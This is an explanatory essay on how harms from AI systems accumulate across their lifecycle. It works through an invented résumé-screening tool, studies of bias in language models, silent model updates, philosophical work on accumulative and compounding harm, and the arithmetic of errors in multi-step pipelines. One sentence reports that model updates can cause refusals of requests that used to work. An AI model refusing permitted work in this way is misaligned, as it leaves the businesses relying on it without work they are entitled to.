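# How harms accumulate across the life of an AI system, and whether organisations can meet their responsibility for them

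## The life of an AI system and the ways it can fail

An AI system is software that uses a model to turn data into predictions, recommendations, text or actions. A model is a mathematical structure whose behaviour comes mostly from examples and only partly from rules written by people. Banks use AI systems to judge credit applications, public agencies to check benefit claims, and employers to sort job applicants. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, learns from vast amounts of text and can then do many of these jobs, though it wasn't built for any one of them.

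The lifecycle of an AI system runs from choosing a problem through gathering data, training and testing a model, building it into a product, and deploying, monitoring and changing that product, to eventually switching it off. Published lists of these stages differ slightly, mostly in wording. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* begins with planning and design, while *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) begins a step earlier, with whether the system is worth having. More importantly, different people make the decisions at different stages, often in different companies and sometimes years apart.

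### A hiring tool from first idea to retirement

In an invented example, a supermarket chain buys a tool to screen the 20,000 applications it receives each year for jobs as shift supervisors. A software firm makes the tool using a large language model that it rents from an AI company. The tool scores each résumé from 0 to 100 and writes a short summary for the chain's recruiters.

The software firm first has to choose the problem, which means deciding what its score will measure, since "good employee" has no set definition. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, discusses this choice. A company might define a good employee as one who sells a lot, or as one who is rarely late. If poorer people live further from work and so arrive late more often, and people with an immigrant background are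 poorer on average, the second definition puts people with an immigrant background at a disadvantage even if they outperform their colleagues in every other respect. It does so before anyone has collected a résumé. The firm in this example avoids punctuality and chooses the rating that a manager gives each new supervisor after a year.

The firm next gathers 40,000 old applications from its retail customers, together with the managers' ratings of the people they hired. It decides which shops and years to include, and whether to trust the ratings. Past decisions reflect the prejudices of the people who made them. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how a British medical school in the 1980s built a program to sort applicants, based on its past admissions decisions. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background much as the staff had.

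The model in this example is trained twice. The AI company trained the general model long before it knew of the supermarket chain, and decided what text to use and what sort of answers to reward. The software firm then fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on the firm's own 40,000 examples. The tool's lifecycle therefore includes much of the lifecycle of another product, and the software firm had no say in that part.

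Whether testing reveals an AI system's mistakes depends on what someone chooses to test. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés in which one candidate was deliberately made better qualified, and asked nine language models to choose between them. When the candidates differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 picked the better one in 98 or 99% of pairs, depending on which other model had written the résumés. When they differed by only one, the figure was 83 or 90%. A firm that tests only on easy pairs will advertise the higher figure, although real applicants for a sought-after job are probably more like the pairs separated by a single qualification.

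At integration, the firm turns the model into a product. It writes the prompt, which is the set of plain-language instructions sent with every résumé, and adds software to extract text from the files applicants upload. Someone decides what happens when the extraction fails. The supermarket chain then deploys the tool, sets a cut-off score, such as 60, and decides whether a recruiter will ever open the files that score below it.

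In daily use, the recruiters decide, mostly by habit, how much weight to give a score of 58 or 75. To monitor the system, the chain must decide what to record. It will learn how the people it hired perform, but almost nothing about the people it screened out unless it interviews some of them anyway. Updating the system means choosing when to accept a new model, a new prompt or new data, and what to test again afterwards. When the chain retires the system, it must decide what to do with the old scores, since three years of them may remain in its personnel files after it cancels the contract.

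### Who does what

The example involves five roles. The AI company is the provider, because it develops a model and supplies it to others. The software firm is the integrator, because it builds a product on another organisation's model. The supermarket chain is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own work. A recruiter who reads the scores is a user. The applicant is the person affected, and may never learn that the tool exists.

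Other papers divide the roles differently. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, separates provider, integrator and deployer in much the same way, but adds overseers, meaning internal reviewers and outside regulators. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, applies the word "deployer" to anyone who puts AI into a product or service, whether for their own staff or for customers. By that definition, the software firm and the supermarket chain are both deployers. Because usage varies, it helps to check which definition a contract or policy paper uses.

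One organisation can hold several of these roles. If the chain had programmers who downloaded a freely available model and built the tool themselves, it would be both integrator and deployer. An AI company that screens its own applicants with its own model is provider, integrator and deployer. Individuals can also hold more than one role. A recruiter who uses the tool and applies for promotion through it is both a user and a person affected.

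When separate organisations hold the roles, it is harder to tell which of them is responsible for a failure. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that the deployer in particular takes over a system for which others have already made many of the important choices. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), job applicants are suing Workday, which supplies personnel software, although the jobs were at other companies. They claim that Workday's tools unlawfully screened them out. The court has ruled only that the claims can go forward.

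### Three kinds of failure

People often say that a system "went wrong" without saying how. Three kinds of failure need separate names because each can occur without the other two.

Unreliability is failure to do the intended task correctly and consistently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes a measure of consistency in which the same task is run many times and scored as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. If the hiring tool handles a certain résumé correctly in five runs out of ten, the score is 0. Nine out of ten gives 0.64, and ten out of ten gives 1. Zero out of ten also gives 1, so a high consistency score does not show that the tool is correct. Average accuracy, in turn, does not show whether a tool that is right 90% of the time always fails on the same tenth of applicants or fails at random on all of them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*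 (2026) adds further questions, such as whether performance survives a change of wording or format, and whether the system is right when it is confident.

Discrimination is unjustified worse treatment of people, or worse results for them, because of the group they belong to. An accurate tool can still discriminate. In tests by Castleman and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better-qualified candidate in 96% of pairs on average, about as accurate as any model they tried. The researchers then made the models choose between equally qualified candidates. Several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, chose some groups more often than others, and White men were chosen least often. Accuracy doesn't prevent this, because when neither candidate is better qualified, any consistent preference must come from something other than qualifications.

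The direction of the preference can vary between tasks. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five somewhat older models 2,484 résumés in male and female versions with identical work history, education and skills. They tested each model in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was between 1% and 3% higher for the male version. Some of that gap came from wording, since the female versions used adjectives like "empathetic" and the male ones adjectives like "decisive". When the researchers gave both versions the same adjectives, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models they tested as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of the four as senior experts.

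The reverse case is a tool that treats all groups alike but works badly for all of them. If the text extractor in the hiring tool drops the last page of every file, applicants of every sex and age lose a page, and the scores mean very little. Castleman and colleagues found something close to this when they tested the model Llama 3.3 70B on pairs built from real résumés. It correctly declined to choose between equally qualified candidates 98% of the time. That is an excellent result for fairness, but a screener that never chose anyone would get a perfect score on the same test. When one candidate was better, the model picked that candidate only 43% of the time and otherwise declined to choose.

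A harmful output is content or an action produced by the system that injures someone, whether or not it was correct for the task. Suppose the hiring tool's summaries include a line on employment gaps for every applicant. One woman's summary correctly states that she spent eight months in psychiatric care, which the tool inferred from the name of a patients' group where she volunteers. She gets the job on her merits. The tool did its task well and favoured nobody, but it injured her by making her medical history available to forty recruiters.

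Current models can readily make inferences of this kind. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, removed names from résumés and added only membership of a college's alumni network. The models' decisions still shifted depending on whether the college was historically Black. A college name can signal things other than race, such as prestige, but suppressing the models' internal representation of race reduced the shift, which is fairly good evidence that the models were responding to race.

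In practice the three failures often occur together, but distinguishing them is useful because they need different fixes. More training data might make the system reliable without reducing discrimination, and neither greater reliability nor less discrimination would have kept the woman's medical history private.

### A system that keeps changing

Real AI systems change after they are deployed, although the discussion so far has treated the hiring tool as fixed. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe the deployed system as a "moving object" because providers alter the model and its built-in instructions after release, and deployers alter prompts and the documents the system draws its answers from. The tool the chain tested in March may therefore differ from the one it uses in June, even if nobody at the chain has changed it.

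Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort these changes by where they happen. A provider can change the model itself, for instance through further training. It can change the system around the model, such as the safety filters or the rules that route a request to one version or another. The same model name can also stand for different behaviour in a chatbot and in the programming interface that business customers use. They define a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects what users see. Even disclosed changes are easy to miss. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. None of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall examined published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service is the one the provider had evaluated.

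For the software firm, the effects can be mundane. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists lower accuracy, refusals of requests that used to work, and answers that other software can no longer read. For example, the firm's program might expect a number, but after an update the model writes "strong candidate" instead. If the program records any non-numeric answer as zero, every strong candidate will then fail the cut-off.

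A model's preferences can also shift while its name stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Of four models he used in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. Given an identical prompt, it showed a different overall pattern of preferences. For example, a clear premium for founders with French names had disappeared. The evidence for a change in the overall pattern is stronger than for a change in any single preference, and the outputs cannot show what caused it. Facchini also read six firms' terms and found none that guaranteed a stable model.

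Replacing one model with another can change who loses out. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models as hiring managers, using pairs of candidates identical except for their names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back candidates with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names, or 212 extra callbacks for every 10,000 applicants from each group. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured candidates with typically Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no clear gap. The study is good evidence that a firm which upgraded through these models would have changed the direction of its tool's bias, quite possibly without noticing, but it is weak evidence about 2023 models in general because it included only one.

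The deployer can also introduce bias with a few sentences in a prompt. Karvonen and Marks began with models that showed almost no racial or gender bias in a simple hiring test. They then added details that a real employer would include: the company's name, a paragraph about its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models now favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%, even though the prompts also included instructions not to discriminate. Such an edit doesn't require a programmer. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) makes the related point that new prompts, model versions and reference documents can all change a product's behaviour while its own code stays the same.

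The conditions in which the system is used also change. The chain may open shops in a region where people write their résumés differently. The supervisor's job may come to involve more stock software and less calling out instructions across a warehouse, so the old ratings no longer reflect what the job requires.

By this point a rejected applicant's score may depend on a definition of "good employee" that the software firm chose, on ratings from managers at other companies, on a model that the provider has since altered, and on a cut-off that the chain set. Each may have looked harmless, or nearly so, to the people responsible for it. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that no single actor has a complete view of how such a system behaves. Harms from different stages may add up, pass from one stage to the next, interact or feed back into the system. How do they combine, and can an organisation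 that controls only some of the stages answer for the result?

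## What it means for harm to accumulate

Chaturvedi and colleagues write that harms "accumulate across the lifecycle", and describe how a harm that nobody addresses at one stage resurfaces at the next. Harm can also build up when nothing passes between stages. Four kinds of accumulation need separate names because they call for different evidence and different repairs.

Aggregation is many separate small harms adding up to a large one. Suppose the supermarket chain's upload page makes every applicant spend ten minutes retyping a work history already in their résumé. With 20,000 applicants a year, that wastes about 3,300 hours. The same arithmetic applies to rare failures. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. If many reactors each contain many components that run this risk daily, a catastrophe will come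 fairly soon. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in a million answers, and answers ten million questions a day, gives dangerous advice about ten times a day.

Propagation happens when a defect from one stage carries into later stages. If managers underrate the women who work for them, and the software firm trains its model on those ratings, the model will tend to score women too low. The chain's cut-off will then exclude some of them. The defect may grow, shrink or stay the same as it passes between stages.

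Compounding occurs when defects interact and cause more harm together than the sum of what each would cause alone. If a hiring tool misreads foreign diplomas, the damage is limited as long as applicants can phone a recruiter to correct the mistake. A dead phone line also does limited damage if the tool reads diplomas properly. When both fail, applicants with foreign diplomas can be wrongly rejected and have no way to get the mistake corrected.

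Reinforcement occurs when a system's effects return as its inputs and strengthen the original defect. Suppose the tool scores applicants from one district 2 points too low. The chain hires fewer of them, the software firm retrains the model on recent hires, and the new model has fewer good supervisors from that district to learn from. If each retraining increases the gap by half, it grows to 3 points, then 4.5, then 6.75. If other data halve the gap each time, it shrinks towards zero, and the loop does not reinforce the defect.

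### A test for compounding

Let H(A) be the extra harm a system does when it has defect A but not B, compared with the same system with neither. H(B) is the extra harm with B alone, and H(A and B) the extra harm with both. The defects compound if

H(A and B) > H(A) + H(B).

Suppose the hiring tool's text extractor loses the list of certificates, which lowers every applicant's score by 4 points. A model update then marks down part-time work, which lowers every score by another 4. The chain rejects anyone who scores below 60. Each wrongful rejection counts as one unit of harm.

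| Score with neither fault | Score with one fault | Score with both | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 76 | 72 | passes in every case |
| 66 | 62 | 58 | fails only with both faults |
| 62 | 58 | 54 | fails with either fault |

The faults compound for the applicant who should have scored 66, who fails only because both are present. For the applicant who should have scored 62, they overlap, since either fault alone would cause the same failure. In Parfit's example of overlap, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, given what the other did, but Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Overlap also makes faults harder to diagnose. If the software firm repairs only the extractor, the second applicant still fails, and its engineers may decide that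 the extractor's fault never mattered.

Whether the two faults compound across all applicants depends on how the scores are distributed, so nobody can work it out from the software alone. People who should score 60 to 63 fail with either fault alone, and people who should score 64 to 67 fail only with both. The joint harm exceeds the sum of the separate harms exactly when the second group is larger than the first, and equals it when the groups are the same size.

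How much harm is attributed to each fault also depends on the baseline. If the extractor broke in March and the update came in June, comparing May with June attributes to the update the whole loss suffered by the applicant who should have scored 66. If the faults had arrived in the opposite order, the same method would have attributed that loss to the extractor. Measuring both faults against a system with neither avoids this problem. The harms still need a common unit, which is easy enough to find for rejections but much harder when one defect keeps people out of jobs and another reveals their medical histories.

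A later stage can also absorb a defect. The applicant who should have scored 80 passes despite both faults because the cut-off leaves room for error. With both faults, everyone who should have scored 60 to 67 scores between 52 and 59. A recruiter who carefully read every file in the fifties would see all of these applicants and could undo the damage completely, but one who glanced at the score and agreed with it would undo none of it. Whether harm accumulates is therefore an empirical question, and a long list of defects is not enough to answer it.

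### When each share is too small to notice

Aggregation also raises a question about blame. Kagan (2011) discusses cases in which the results are bad if enough people act in a certain way, although no one person's act seems to make a difference. A firm that slightly slants a few of the millions of texts people read each day could sincerely say that what it does seems to make no difference.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), called such harms accumulative. One car's exhaust hurts nobody, but the air becomes dangerous once the total passes a threshold. Feinberg was examining the principle that the law may restrict conduct that harms others, which is hard to apply here because banning all exhaust would stop people driving and allowing it without limit would poison them. He concluded that a public authority has to decide how much is tolerable and allocate it. On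 this view, a driver who exceeds the permitted amount does wrong even if their share is imperceptible. Where no authority has set a limit, there is little ground for blaming any particular contributor.

Andrew Kernohan, in *Liberalism, Equality, and Cultural Oppression* (1998), extended the idea from smoke to attitudes. Many small expressions of contempt for a group can together damage its members' sense of their own worth, even if nobody can trace the damage to a single remark. Kernohan argued that a liberal state may still act against this harm, chiefly by promoting equality rather than punishing speakers.

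Parfit does blame the contributor. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but together the turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and holds that each acts just as wrongly as before.

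Parfit has an answer to the objection that pain which doesn't feel any worse isn't any worse. If no single turn makes the pain worse, the pain after one turn is no worse than at the start, the pain after two is no worse than after one, and so on. After a thousand turns, the victim's agony would have to be no worse than the mild pain at the start, which is absurd. So either pain can worsen imperceptibly, or steps that each make nothing worse can together make things much worse. In both cases, the defence that nobody could notice the difference fails.

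Why each torturer acts wrongly is less settled. The reason could be the thousand tiny increases in pain he causes, or his membership of a group that together causes agony. Parfit tests this with a Single Torturer, who imperceptibly worsens severe pain that has natural causes. In 1984 Parfit was inclined to think this wrong but preferred to rely on the group explanation, because more people would accept it. Jeff McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, reports that Parfit changed this in a later printing. He could not see why it should matter whether someone adds to harm done by other people or by nature.

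McMahan thinks both explanations miss something. He imagines a thousand Inflictors, each of whom gives a barely perceptible shock to a thousand people, with no overlap between their victims, so a million people each feel a faint annoyance for eight hours. Each Inflictor causes as much total pain as a Harmless Torturer whose individual shocks are just as faint, but what the Inflictor does seems far less wrong. McMahan thinks this is because the Harmless Torturer adds to a very great harm to particular people, and the Inflictor doesn't. If he is right, a provider can't judge how serious its small error is without knowing what else is happening to the people affected.

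Under Parfit's principle, contributors act wrongly only if they know the facts and believe that enough others will act in the same way, which requires them to know a lot. Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objects that he assumes there is an easy, practical way to assign responsibility for single acts from the total effects of a set of acts. The objection is strong for AI systems, because the software firm can measure the 4 points people lose because of its extractor but may have no idea what an applicant has lost elsewhere.

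Kagan tries to show that a single contributor is responsible without relying on the group. He argues that if many contributions make things worse, some of them must trigger the change. Suppose harm rises in steps, one for every hundred contributions. A contributor who doesn't know where the steps fall has a 1% chance of triggering a harm equal to a hundred contributors' shares, so the expected harm of contributing is one share. The argument works well where harm really does rise in steps. Parfit's torturers are a harder case, because the victim couldn't notice any single step in the pain.

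### The same people, repeatedly

In *Coming to Terms with Chance* (2009), the communications scholar Oscar Gandy used the term "cumulative disadvantage" for the way statistical judgements in one area of life worsen people's chances in others. A poor credit record can raise the price of insurance and make it harder to rent a flat. Someone who then has to live far from available jobs will have more trouble repairing the record. Decisions that each do limited harm can add up to a serious disadvantage when they keep affecting the same people.

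In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), Benjamin Eidelson explains why the total harm can exceed the sum of individual losses. In the United States, race strongly affects where people live and whom they know, so when one Black person loses a job, friends and relatives also lose a contact who might have helped them. Losses concentrated in this way are far worse for the people concerned than the same losses scattered through the population. Harm can also reinforce itself, even when no computer is involved. Employers who treat race as a sign of low skill give Black applicants less reason to invest in skills, which can make the stereotype more accurate.

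In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Deborah Hellman (2020) asks what a decision-maker owes to someone whom others have already wronged. She argues that a decision-maker compounds an earlier injustice when two conditions hold: the decision-maker takes the injustice, or its direct effects, as a reason for the decision, and the decision makes the harm of that injustice worse. In her view, the decision-maker then bears some responsibility for the added harm, and this counts as a moral reason against the decision.

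Hellman's main example is Amy, whose partner has abused her. Victims of domestic abuse are more likely to die within the year, so a life insurer that prices accurately will charge Amy more. The abuse has already harmed her, and now it also raises what she pays for insurance. In another example, Aliyah went to a school that the state had unjustly underfunded, and an employer turns her down because she lacks the skills it wants. The employer cares only about skills, but Hellman thinks it still bears some responsibility, because it chose its criteria knowing how unequal schooling had been.

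Better data would not help either woman. Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate, such as biased managers' ratings, from injustice that causes the disadvantages that data accurately record. Correcting the ratings improves both accuracy and fairness. But Amy's higher risk is real, so a more accurate model will only detect it more reliably.

Hellman defines "compounding" differently from the test above, although Amy's case would pass that test. Her premium rises only if she is abused and the insurer has the pricing rule. She then suffers the abuse and also pays more, which is worse than the sum of the harms that the abuse and the rule would each cause alone. But the test presupposes two defects, and Hellman and her critics disagree about whether an accurate pricing rule is a defect.

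One objection to Hellman's principle is that it would condemn many accurate predictions. Income, health, education and credit history all partly reflect past injustice, and lenders and employers could hardly make decisions without using any of them. Hellman replies that the principle gives a reason against using such predictions, which other reasons can outweigh. She accepts that it may make a difference only in close cases, such as when two applicants are nearly equal. She also accepts that an insurer acting alone might lose its customers to competitors, so a law binding all insurers may be necessary.

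This reply deals with the word "condemn", but Eidelson has a sharper version of the objection. Suppose a state refuses a prisoner early release because a personality test shows a tendency to violence, which the prisoner has as a result of being abused as a child. The state would use the same test in a world without child abuse. Eidelson can't see that it wrongs this prisoner any more than it wrongs an equally dangerous one who has been just as unlucky in some other way. He suspects that Hellman's examples trouble people for other reasons, such as the thought of adding burdens to someone already badly off. Hellman answers that their intuitions may simply differ. Aarhus University's *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* summarises an article in which Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen likewise finds a better explanation in a duty not to cause further harm to people who are already unjustly worse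 off.

The critics seem right about the personality test, and Hellman seems right that accuracy doesn't settle whether a decision is acceptable. Eidelson himself agrees with Hellman on this. He would object even to a selector who predicted every candidate's performance perfectly, if the selector's choices kept opportunities away from groups that already had few.

### Three hard cases

If an update adds one minute to a task that a million people each do once, they lose nearly 17,000 hours in total, or almost two years. This is aggregation, but McMahan's Inflictors suggest that the update is much less bad than taking two years from one person, because nobody loses more than a minute.

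But always ignoring single minutes would be a mistake. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) quotes a later argument of Parfit's against the claim that one extra year of life for one person is better than one extra minute for any number of others. A year contains about half a million minutes. If a community of just over a million people acts on that claim once for each member, everyone gains a year. If it had instead given everyone else a minute each time, each person would have gained about a million minutes, or nearly two years. The argument depends on the same people receiving the minutes each time. A single update doesn't repeatedly affect the same people in this way, but if a thousand firms each waste a minute of the same users' time, each user loses almost 17 hours.

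In the second case, ten firms use the same tool and all reject the same applicant. Suppose each firm mistakenly rejects one good applicant in ten, and 1,000 good applicants apply to all ten firms. That makes 1,000 wrongful rejections on average. If the firms' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is one in ten billion. If the firms share a tool that always makes the same mistakes, each firm's error rate stays the same, but the 1,000 rejections fall on 100 people, ten each.

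One wrongful rejection might delay a good applicant by only a week, because another firm will hire her. Ten may keep her out of the occupation altogether, which is much worse than losing ten weeks, so the harm compounds. The supplier, however, has only one defect to fix, and fixing it would help all 100 people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a related argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that an arbitrary mistake by one lender is not in itself a moral concern, but can become one when every lender makes the same mistake and shuts a person out of borrowing. Lenders can make the same mistake even with different products, if the makers trained them on data with the same flaw.

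Each firm also can't say that it did only a tenth of the harm. Parfit rejects this kind of division with a case in which four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners. If each rescuer counts only a quarter of the benefit, or 25 lives, one of them should leave to save fifty people elsewhere, and then the hundred miners die. Parfit's case shows that an act should be judged by the difference it makes, given what others do. If each of the ten firms would have hired the applicant but for the mistake, each rejection makes the difference between a job and no job, given the other nine. The firms may not know this about one another, but the supplier has a list of its customers.

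In the third case, two defects cancel out for some applicants. The extractor drops the second page of every résumé, which lowers the scores of applicants with two-page résumés by 10 points, and a model update raises every score by 10. An applicant with a two-page résumé who should score 65 still scores 65. Each defect alone would do harm, but together they do this applicant none, so no harm has accumulated. If the firm now repairs the extractor, every score will be 10 points too high. Even before the repair, an applicant with a one-page résumé loses nothing to the extractor and still gains 10 points from the update. The average score could therefore look nearly normal while the tool systematically favoured people with shorter résumés.

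### Accumulation and the long causal chain

Harm accumulates when the size of the loss depends on how many contributions are added together. A long chain of events can cause a loss without any accumulation. Suppose a digger cuts a cable, a data centre loses power, the provider diverts requests to a slower model, the hiring tool times out, and 300 applicants miss a deadline. Preventing any one of the first four events would have saved all 300, and a longer chain would not have made the loss any larger. With the upload page that makes people retype their work history, the harm does accumulate, because sparing one applicant saves only ten minutes of the total.

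An accident can also involve compounding. If the data centre's backup generator had been broken for a year, the cut cable and the broken generator would together meet the test for compounding, because neither alone would have stopped the hiring tool.

Safety engineers have long used methods that trace an accident back through a chain of component failures and human errors. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) contrast these methods with an approach that the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s, in which safety depends on how people, software and institutions interact. They adapted her approach to AI and tried it on three systems, including a warning tool for sepsis in premature babies. They report that it can reveal hazards that arise as several unrelated problems build up. A search for the component that failed may miss such hazards, because each component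 may be within its limits. If the software firm tolerates errors of up to 5 points in any part of the hiring tool, both 4-point faults pass inspection, and the applicant who should have scored 66 is still rejected.

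## How errors pass from one stage to the next

Where an error enters an AI system largely determines what will remove it. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, illustrate this with two invented projects. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves because the original data had included too few women. A colleague's hiring model rates few women as suitable, so he adds more women to his data too, but the results don't change. His model had learned from people's ratings, which were a poor guide to how qualified the women were, and the added ratings had the same fault.

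The framework sorts sources of harm by the stage at which they enter. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) listed six sources, and the 2021 revision added learning bias.

| Source | How the harm enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but the world they describe is unjust | A language tool links "nurse" with women because the texts it learned from do |
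| Representation bias | The data contain too few examples of some people or places | A model trained on photos of which 45% come from the United States and 2.1% from India is worse at recognising Indian bridegrooms |
| Measurement bias | The recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the one that matters | Arrests stand in for crime, although police watch some communities more closely |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that need different ones | A general-purpose tool mistakes a local rapper's lyrics for threats |
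| Learning bias | A choice in training widens the gaps between groups | Engineers shrink a model, and it loses most accuracy on the rarer kinds of case |
| Evaluation bias | The test data don't resemble the people the system will serve | Women with dark skin make up 7.4% and 4.4% of two face benchmarks, so high scores hide poor results for them |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something it wasn't built to do | Courts use a score for the risk of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence |

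(Aggregation bias comes from lumping different groups together in one model. It has nothing to do with aggregation in the sense of many small harms adding up.)

Suresh and Guttag say that the categories overlap and that some affect others. Learning bias, for instance, can make an existing shortage of data about a group more harmful to that group. Evaluation bias lets damage from earlier stages go undetected, though it doesn't damage the model itself. The framework is most useful for ruling out repairs that can't work. In the supermarket example, the managers' ratings are a measurement problem, so collecting another 40,000 won't help. The framework is less useful for estimating how often errors pass from one stage to the next, or how large they are when they do.

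### Data cascades

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. The interviews took place between May and July 2020 and lasted about 75 minutes each. All the practitioners worked on uses where mistakes can hurt people or other living things, such as cancer diagnosis, lending and preventing poaching. The researchers coded the transcripts for "data cascades", chains of events in which a problem with data causes trouble further on. Forty-nine practitioners (92%) described at least one cascade, and 45.3% described two or more in a given project.

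The most common trigger, mentioned by 29 people, was the physical world. Teams trained models on clean data from controlled settings, then deployed them amid dust, rain and badly maintained equipment. Some models for detecting eye disease failed because of specks of dust on the images. Another 23 people traced a cascade to developers who made decisions about data without knowing the field. One Indian team built a model to predict where poachers would strike, but the patrollers who had to use it disputed the locations, and most past attacks turned out to be missing from the data. If the patrollers had followed the predictions, they might have crowded into the wrong areas and left others open to poachers. The other triggers were conflicting incentives (17 people) and poor documentation between organisations (11). Cascades triggered by the physical world took the longest to show, up to two or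 three years, and almost always appeared after deployment.

The 92% is the share of interviewees who recalled a cascade, not the share of AI projects that suffer one. The researchers recruited partly through professional networks and personal contacts, and they relied on what people told them. Almost every experienced engineer has probably been caught out by bad data at some point, so a high figure is unsurprising. The findings on how long cascades went unnoticed and where they were discovered are more informative, because they explain why testing before release caught so little.

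Later interviews suggest that the problem has persisted through several generations of models. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations, most of them in the car industry, between April and June 2026 for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*. Teams owned individual data sources, models or checks, but nobody owned the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. Faults had also become harder to trace to their source. When one model turns camera images directly into steering, an engineer who sees the car do something wrong can't easily tell whether the images, the training data or the model caused it.

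One of these engineers works with three-dimensional road scans in which people label the lane markings by hand. There are far too many scans for anyone to check them all, so his team trains a model on the labels, runs it over the same data, and treats a large disagreement between model and label as a sign that the label is wrong. This catches far more errors than a human team could. But because the model was trained on labels of the same kind, the check will miss errors that the labellers make consistently, and those errors will go back into training. The value of such a check depends on how errors pass from one stage to the next.

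### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a job takes n steps, step i goes wrong with probability εᵢ, and the final result is right only if every step is right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the steps go right is the product of their separate chances, so

error = 1 − ∏(1 − εᵢ) = 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ).

A system with ten steps that are each right 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of success (0.99¹⁰). A system with twenty steps that are each right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰). A supplier could truthfully advertise every component of the second system as 95% accurate, even though nearly two runs in three would fail.

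In *Cognitive Cells*, a proposal for studying groups of small language models, Ferreira (2026) gives this formula and says that the errors compound, as engineers often do. They don't compound by the stricter test, since two steps with 5% error each produce a failed run 9.75% of the time, slightly less than the sum of 10%. The total is lower because a run in which both steps go wrong counts as one failure. The formula applies to a chain in which no step can recover from an error in the one before.

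The 36% figure assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If 5% of résumés are badly scanned and every step fails on exactly those, the system succeeds 95% of the time, however many steps it has. If each of the twenty steps instead fails on a different 5%, the failures cover every résumé and the system never succeeds. Separate accuracy figures for the twenty steps are therefore compatible with any result between 0% and 95%. An engineer can avoid assuming independence by testing each step only on runs in which every earlier step succeeded. Multiplying those figures gives the system's exact accuracy, but few suppliers can collect them because the earlier steps often belong to another company.

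The formula also holds only if nobody fixes errors along the way. Suppose a check after each step finds and fixes 80% of the errors. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of getting through twenty steps without an error rises from 36% to 82%. False alarms also accumulate. If each check wrongly stops 5% of good work, twenty checks will interrupt 64% of error-free runs, and people who face that many alarms tend to start ignoring them.

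### Repair by majority

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1950s that a designer can build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by duplicating the parts and using majority votes to correct errors along the way. In the earlier example of twenty steps that are each right 95% of the time, each step could run three times and pass on the majority answer. That answer is wrong only when at least two of the three runs are wrong, which happens 0.725% of the time (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). The whole chain then succeeds about 86% of the time, provided that the runs err independently and the vote itself never fails.

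Ferreira restates the construction for AI systems. After every k steps, r checkers examine the partial result, and a majority of them corrects it before the work continues. This checking stage must make fewer errors than have built up since the last one, or it will do more harm than good. The extra work is of the order of r/k, so three checkers every six steps add about 50%. As Ferreira says, this can keep a chain of any length reliable, but longer chains need larger majorities. With three copies per step, a chain of 200 steps succeeds only 23% of the time, and five copies raise that to 79%.

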